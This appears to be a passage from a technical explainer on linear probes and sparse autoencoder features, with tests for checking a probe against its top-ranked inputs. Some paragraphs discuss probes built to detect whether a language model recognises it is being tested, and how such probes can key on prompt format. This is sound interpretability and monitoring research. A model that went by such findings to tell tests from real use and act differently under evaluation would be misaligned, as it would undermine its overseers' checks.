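| 17 | 0.57 | 56° |
| 24 | 0.20 | 78° |

With 25 such features, u is exactly 0.2 times their sum, so any linear detector that responds to u must also respond to at least one of them. In practice, however, only a few features are present at once, and a cut-off can remove small amounts of interference.

An SAE uses one direction in its encoder to detect each feature and another in its decoder to represent it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu et al., 2024) measured how far apart these directions are in SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts, where an embedding is a single vector that summarises a text. In an SAE with 9,216 features, trained on 1,536-dimensional embeddings of computer science abstracts, the mean cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was 0.57, an angle of about 55 degrees. The two directions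 had been parallel at the start of training.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the difference to superposition. Features that closely resembled another feature tended to have a lower cosine between encoder and decoder, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was slight. This may be because similarity to the nearest feature doesn't capture the combined effect of all the neighbours. In the example above, one neighbour with a cosine of 0.4 would lower the detector's cosine with u to 0.92, while five neighbours at 0.2 would lower it to 0.89.

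Saying that a probe matches an SAE feature is ambiguous, because the feature has both an encoder direction and a decoder direction. A logistic regression probe only has to detect a concept, so it should resemble the encoder direction. The difference of class means should resemble the decoder direction if the two classes differ only in that concept. The encoder direction also determines which inputs rank highest for the feature, but the feature moves their activation vectors along the decoder direction.

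### Forcing the two directions together

Some SAEs use the same weights for the encoder and decoder. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose a looser constraint in *Aligned Training*. For each feature, they calculate the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions, which they call the alignment score. In SAEs for several language models, the scores formed two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. Features with higher scores were more likely to appear in a second, larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and were somewhat easier for a language model to describe (a correlation of 0.32).

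Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every feature by calculating the encoder direction as

e = z + d (1 − z · d) / ‖d‖²

where z is a vector that training can adjust freely. If the activation vector is d at some strength, the encoder's dot product with it now equals that strength.

This constraint does not fix the angle between the two directions. In the example with u and v, the detector r/0.96 has a dot product of 1 with u and 0 with v, but is 11.5 degrees from u. A detector that has to cancel 17 features can satisfy the constraint at a cosine of 0.57. Aligned training therefore still allows the encoder to cancel other features.

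Brzozowski and Chung tested aligned training on SAEs for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. With standard training, about 20% of the features in the smaller SAEs never became active. Aligned training reduced this almost to zero, improved reconstruction, and made SAEs trained from different random starting points more alike. Using identical weights for the encoder and decoder also left fewer inactive features but made reconstruction worse, as one would expect if superposed features need different directions for detection and representation.

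Brzozowski and Chung cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that separately trained large SAEs may share as few as 30% of their features. A probe could therefore match a feature in one SAE but none in another trained on the same data.

### When an SAE feature misses what the probe detects

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE feature can point in roughly the same direction as a probe and still miss inputs that the probe detects. They asked Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words, a property that is easy to label, and trained a logistic regression probe for each letter on the activations at the word. They then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe. Usually one feature, or at most a couple, was clearly more similar than the rest.

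The SAE sometimes split the concept for a letter into two features. For L, one feature responded to words beginning with "l" and the other to words beginning with "L". A probe that used both features did noticeably better than a probe that used either one alone. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this splitting a serious problem, because the top examples show what each feature detects.

Feature 6510 in layer 3 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the cosine for feature 6510. But it is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

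Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model uses this contribution. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other feature. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test after removing the part of the feature's direction that lay along the S probe. For "short", the model gets the information that the word starts with S from the "short" feature. They call this feature absorption.

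It happens because SAE training rewards sparsity. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", so that the word "short" produces s + t. An SAE with one feature for each needs both, at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. If the second feature's decoder points along s + t instead, that feature can reproduce the same vector alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty on activity is lower, as long as the first feature stays silent. An encoder along s − t achieves this:

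(s − t) · s = 1

(s − t) · (s + t) = 0

A probe that detects every word starting with S can use s as its direction. This direction matches the first feature's decoder exactly and has a cosine of 0.71 with its encoder, but the feature never fires on the word "short", which the probe detects.

Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. The SAE feature for the more common one did not activate when the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases.

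Top examples can't reveal this fault. The strongest inputs for feature 6510 could all be words that start with S, which would fit the label. The S words that fail to activate the feature have an activation of zero, the same as words that start with other letters.

None of the hundreds of SAEs tested on Gemma 2 2B matched the probes' F1. In SAEs with few active features per token, letter features tended to be precise but miss many words. With more active features per token, they caught more words but made more false detections. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser SAEs, so adding features does not prevent it. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs for two other language models.

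The original first-letter test probably underestimates how often absorption happens, because it counts a case only if all the letter's own features are inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows for up to three absorbing features and extends the test from letters to families of concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes SAEs that learn hierarchies of features, keeps the original test.

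All these tests use a probe as the standard for the SAE. That is reasonable for first letters, where the labels are certain and Chanin and colleagues confirmed that a probe direction affects the model. It would be riskier for a concept such as deception, because a disagreement could just as well mean that the probe had learned something other than deception.

### Concepts that a linear probe misses

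A linear probe can also fail to find a concept that the network represents clearly. A small text classifier, built as a puzzle, detects eight properties of short texts, including whether they mention food or a country. Linear probes on one of its layers detect seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe's AUROC is 0.49, no better than guessing, but a small nonlinear probe reaches 0.99.

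The classifier uses the same direction for food and for countries. The sign of an activation vector's projection onto this direction shows whether the text mentions food. The size of the projection shows whether it mentions a country, with small values meaning that it does. Some made-up values illustrate the arrangement:

| Text mentions | Projection | Projection squared |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | 3 | 9 |
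| Food and a country | 1 | 1 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

Texts with and without a country both have an average projection of 0, so the difference of class means is zero. No single cut-off on the projection separates the two groups, but a cut-off on its square separates them perfectly in this table. In the real classifier, the squared projection has an AUROC of 0.98.

The highest-scoring texts mention food but no country, and the lowest-scoring texts mention neither, so the only clue to the country concept is that countries are absent from both ends. About half of the texts in the classifier's data mention a country, so the chance of finding none in 20 randomly chosen texts is about one in a million. But someone would have to think of checking for countries, and if only 1% of texts mentioned one, their absence from 20 examples would be unsurprising.

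Inputs from the middle of a direction's range would show the concept. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, examined the whole range of values along directions in the image classifier Inception-V1. They used standard statistical methods to find directions along which a layer's activations vary, then synthesised images for evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values in the data. Along one direction in the first layer, vertical stripes become steadily finer, and along another, the light and dark sides of an edge swap places. The image for the highest value alone would not show either change.

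For a concept like the classifier's countries, real inputs would probably be more useful than synthesised ones. In Dey and colleagues' method, the middle of each range is close to the average activation vector, and an image of that average may not show what the inputs in the middle of the range have in common.

Some features need more than one direction. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2024), who found clusters of SAE features that together represent something with several dimensions that do not separate into independent features. An angle is a simple example. Dey and colleagues describe earlier research in which the orientation of a curve explained the activations of several curve-detecting neurons in Inception-V1. Suppose a layer stores an orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A direction at angle φ then gives the score

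cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ = cos(θ − φ)

which is highest when θ = φ. Every direction in the plane has a clear strongest input, a curve at one particular angle, but no direction has a strongest input that represents orientation in general.

A probe for one position on a circle can still work well. If a language model stored the days of the week at seven evenly spaced points on a circle, a probe pointing at Monday would give Monday a score of 1, Sunday and Tuesday 0.62, and the other days less than zero. The top inputs would all be about Monday, and their activations in the circle's plane would point exactly along the probe. These inputs would not show that the days form a circle. To see that, one would have to compare the probes for all seven days and find that their directions lie in one plane, with equal angles between consecutive days.

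Groups of related SAE features do not always form such shapes. O'Neill and colleagues applied Engels and colleagues' method to families of features, each consisting of a general feature and more specific ones that tend to be active with it. They found no circles or other curved structures in the families they plotted. Many points lay on straight lines, where only one feature of the family was active.

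## How can one test whether a probe and its strongest inputs agree?

A probe's strongest inputs can look wrong because the weights are cancelling noise, a rare feature dominates the highest scores, the probe has learned the contexts in which the concept appears, or the training set was too small to determine a direction. The six tests below help distinguish these explanations.

The same example, with invented figures, illustrates each test. A researcher trains a probe for bicycles on a layer with 2,000 neurons, using 500 photographs with a bicycle and 500 without. On held-out photographs, the probe has an AUROC of 0.98. She then ranks a million unlabelled photographs by the probe's score. About 1% of them show a bicycle, but nearly all of the top 200 show iron railings. She rescales the scores so that ordinary photographs without a bicycle average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and photographs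 with a bicycle average 3.

### Compare the weights with the activation pattern

A large angle between w and the activations of the top inputs may only mean that the weights cancel noise. A researcher can test this by calculating the activation pattern, which is each neuron's covariance with the probe's score, and then the cosine between that pattern and w. If she standardised the activations before training, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did, she first needs to divide each weight by that neuron's standard deviation.

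The estimate needs many inputs, preferably ones that the probe was not trained on. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations, so that the true pattern points exactly along w. In a sample of N inputs, every other direction still has some accidental covariance with the score. With d dimensions, the cosine between w and the estimated pattern is then about

1 / √(1 + d/N)

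For 2,000 dimensions and 100 inputs, this cosine is 0.22, which corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees even though the true angle is zero. With 100,000 inputs, it is 0.99. Estimating the pattern doesn't require labels, so a large unlabelled dataset solves the problem.

A covariance-adjusted probe, w = S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), needs labels, and a shortage of them harms it more. S is the covariance within the two classes, and an estimate of it from N examples can be non-zero in at most N − 2 independent directions. With 1,000 photographs, S has no inverse because the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 1,002 of the 2,000 directions, although new photographs will vary along them.

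Shrinkage replaces S with S + λI. Along an eigenvector of S with variance e, the probe then multiplies the difference of means by 1/(e + λ) instead of 1/e. If λ is 1, a direction with an estimated variance of 0 gets a factor of 1 instead of an infinite one, and a direction with a variance of 9 gets a factor of 0.1. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of the average variance per neuron, because that average is about 0.01 in LLaMA and several thousand in Gemma. Setting λ to the average gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to one with the same variance in every direction. A researcher can try several multiples and keep the one with the best AUROC on held-out data.

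Shrinkage is riskier when calculating the pattern. Multiplying S + λI by w gives Sw + λw, so a large λ pulls the pattern towards w whatever the data, and can make the two appear to match.

For the bicycle probe, the cosine between w and the pattern is 0.30. The researcher also averages the activation vectors in each of two groups of photographs and subtracts the dataset's average from each result. The difference has a cosine of 0.9 with the pattern for photographs that score between 4 and 5, but only 0.2 for the top 200. Noise cancelling therefore explains why high-scoring activations generally point in a different direction from w, but it doesn't explain the railings. This test also can't show whether the label "bicycle" is right.

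### Rank a large dataset in two ways

The next step is to rank the unlabelled dataset by w and by the difference of class means, and to count how many of the top inputs in each list show the concept. The person counting should see the inputs from both lists mixed with random ones, without knowing where each came from. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because people who trained a probe for a named concept may too readily assume that it found that concept.

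Only 5 of the top 200 photographs for w (2.5%) show a bicycle, compared with a base rate of 1%. The other 195 show railings. The top 200 for the difference of means include 172 photographs of bicycles, 9 of railings and 19 of other things, although this direction has a lower AUROC (0.92) than w. The two lists have about a dozen photographs in common.

Only the list for w lacks bicycles, so the researcher should look for something that w weights much more heavily than the difference of means does. If both lists had lacked bicycles, she would suspect the training labels, or a feature that scores highly in both directions. The comparison can't identify what w is weighting, because photographs of railings may have other things in common. It also doesn't show how the probe behaves below the top 200.

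### Sample inputs from the whole range of scores

To find out whether the top of the ranking is typical, divide the scores into bands and label a random sample from each, say 50 photographs. In the invented dataset, the true shares are:

| Score | Photographs | Share with a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 832,700 | 0.03% |
| 1 to 2 | 135,800 | 1% |
| 2 to 3 | 24,600 | 14% |
| 3 to 4 | 4,700 | 72% |
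| 4 to 5 | 1,460 | 93% |
| 5 to 6 | 390 | 56% |
| Above 6 | 260 | 5% |

The share rises steadily up to a score of 5 and then drops sharply. A probe that had learned nothing about bicycles would not produce the rise, so the railings must be a problem only in the tail, like the polished chrome in the earlier example.

Small samples can miss rare errors in the large bands. The lowest band contains about 230 bicycles that the probe missed, but a sample of 50 photographs from it would probably include none of them. The bands also reflect whatever tends to appear with bicycles, so the rise could in principle be due to streets rather than bicycles.

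### Change only the concept, or only its surroundings

Matched pairs differ only in the concept, so comparing their scores separates its effect from that of its surroundings. Pahde and colleagues made their pairs by inserting the concept, but one can also remove it. The researcher edits the bicycle out of 200 photographs, and their average score falls from 3.0 to 0.6. Ordinary photographs average 0, so the bicycle contributes 2.4 points and its surroundings contribute 0.6. Removing another object of similar size lowers the score by only 0.1, which suggests the editing has little effect. She then covers only the spokes, and the score falls by 1.8. Editing the railings out of photographs without a bicycle lowers their average from 6 to 0.2.

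Hard negatives are inputs that lack the concept but share its usual context or appearance. The bicycle probe has an AUROC of 0.96 against empty cycle lanes, which score 0.6 on average, but only 0.02 against railings, which means a railing nearly always scores higher than a bicycle.

One can find hard negatives by collecting the probe's own false positives, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did to train their false-positive probes. These can show what goes wrong, but not how often, because the probe gets all of them wrong by definition. Handmade negatives may be too easy. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tests models that match images with captions. In one comparison, the correct item beat handmade negatives 79% to 91% of the time, but negatives mined from the whole dataset only 63% to 74% of the time. On another benchmark the handmade negatives were harder, so both kinds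 are worth using.

The test set also has to be large enough. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of test inputs needed to distinguish a given AUROC from guessing:

n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 (AUROC − 0.5)²)

The acceptable risks of a false alarm and a miss determine z₁ and z₂, respectively. For risks of 5% and 20%, z₁ is 1.64 and z₂ is 0.84, so detecting an AUROC of 0.60 requires just over 200 inputs, and detecting one of 0.55 requires about 825.

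Tests on text often need to control for wording or format. Some probes are meant to detect whether a prompt is a test of the model. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that such probes can reach nearly 100% accuracy from format alone when the tests look like benchmarks and the real requests look casual. It addresses this by including tests and real requests in both formats. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that share the same morally loaded verb, so that a probe for moral content can't rely on that verb.

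Probes can pass such tests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that saw only the text.

These tests cover only the contexts that someone thought to include. Few people would have put railings in a test set for bicycles before seeing the ranking. An edit can also change more than the concept, for instance by leaving a blurred patch that affects the score.

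### Train control probes on random labels

With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can usually separate its training set under any labels, so perfect training accuracy means little. Held-out accuracy can also mislead if the probe recognises individual items that appear in both sets. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk for probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

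Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Using activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, though the two probes did almost equally well on the real task.

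Control tasks can overturn a probe's result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports six nonlinear probes of language models that seemed to detect an object's colour, but their control probes did as well or better. One probe scored 0.82 and its control 0.88.

The method has drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task is unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from an untrained model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are unnecessary when the dataset's design already rules out memorising.

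A more serious limitation here is that random labels also remove the correlation between a concept and its surroundings. A car probe that detects only roads would therefore have high selectivity. This means high selectivity can't establish that the activations encode the named concept, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it that way. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore recommends a second control, the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of inputs.

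*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied both ideas to directions meant to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. A classifier that only counted words separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also recomputed published directions, which average the differences between paired prompts, after flipping the sign of randomly chosen pairs. These randomised directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because each score is the best result from any layer, which gives a random direction many chances to score well.

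For the bicycle probe, the researcher assigns a random label to each type of scene, such as kitchens or harbours, and trains 20 control probes. The controls average an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.98 for the real probe, so recognising types of scene can't explain most of its accuracy. She also inspects each control's top 200 photographs. Railings don't dominate any of these lists, so they probably don't score highly in every direction. Twenty controls allow only a rough check because, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, a result that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

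### Repeat the training

If the railings were an accident of one small training set, they should disappear from the top of the ranking when the researcher trains the probe on different photographs. Changing only the random seed tests much less, because logistic regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weights has only one solution, which every seed should reach. Related inputs, such as photographs of the same street, also have to stay in the same split. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this by keeping all activations from one question together.

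The researcher trains five more bicycle probes on new splits. The median pairwise cosine similarity of their weights is 0.85, and railings come first in all five rankings. The problem is therefore stable across splits, but this test can't rule out a bias that all the splits share.

Noël's experiments show that a stable direction can depend heavily on how the data were made. He wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs of wordings. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. In one model family, the choice of wording determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. He recommends reporting the result for every wording, along with the score of a meaningless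 direction and details such as which tokens enter the average. For a bicycle probe, the equivalent would be collecting photographs from several unrelated sources.

### The diagnosis

The bicycle probe's main problem is that it relies heavily on thin parallel bars. Spokes account for most of a bicycle's effect on the score, and railings, which have many more bars, score twice as high. The surroundings contribute only 0.6 of the 3 points, and the angle between the probe's weights and its pattern is not a fault.

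The probe never learned the difference because its training data probably included no railings without a bicycle. Only about 500 of the million photographs show this, so 500 random negatives had a 78% chance of including none. A held-out set of the same size would usually miss them too, so the probe could still have an AUROC of 0.98.

The researcher should add railings to the negative examples, retrain the probe, and repeat the ranking and the matched pairs. If radiators or shopping trolleys then rank highest instead, adding more negatives one kind at a time may not be enough, because the layer may have no single direction that separates bicycles from everything else with bars.
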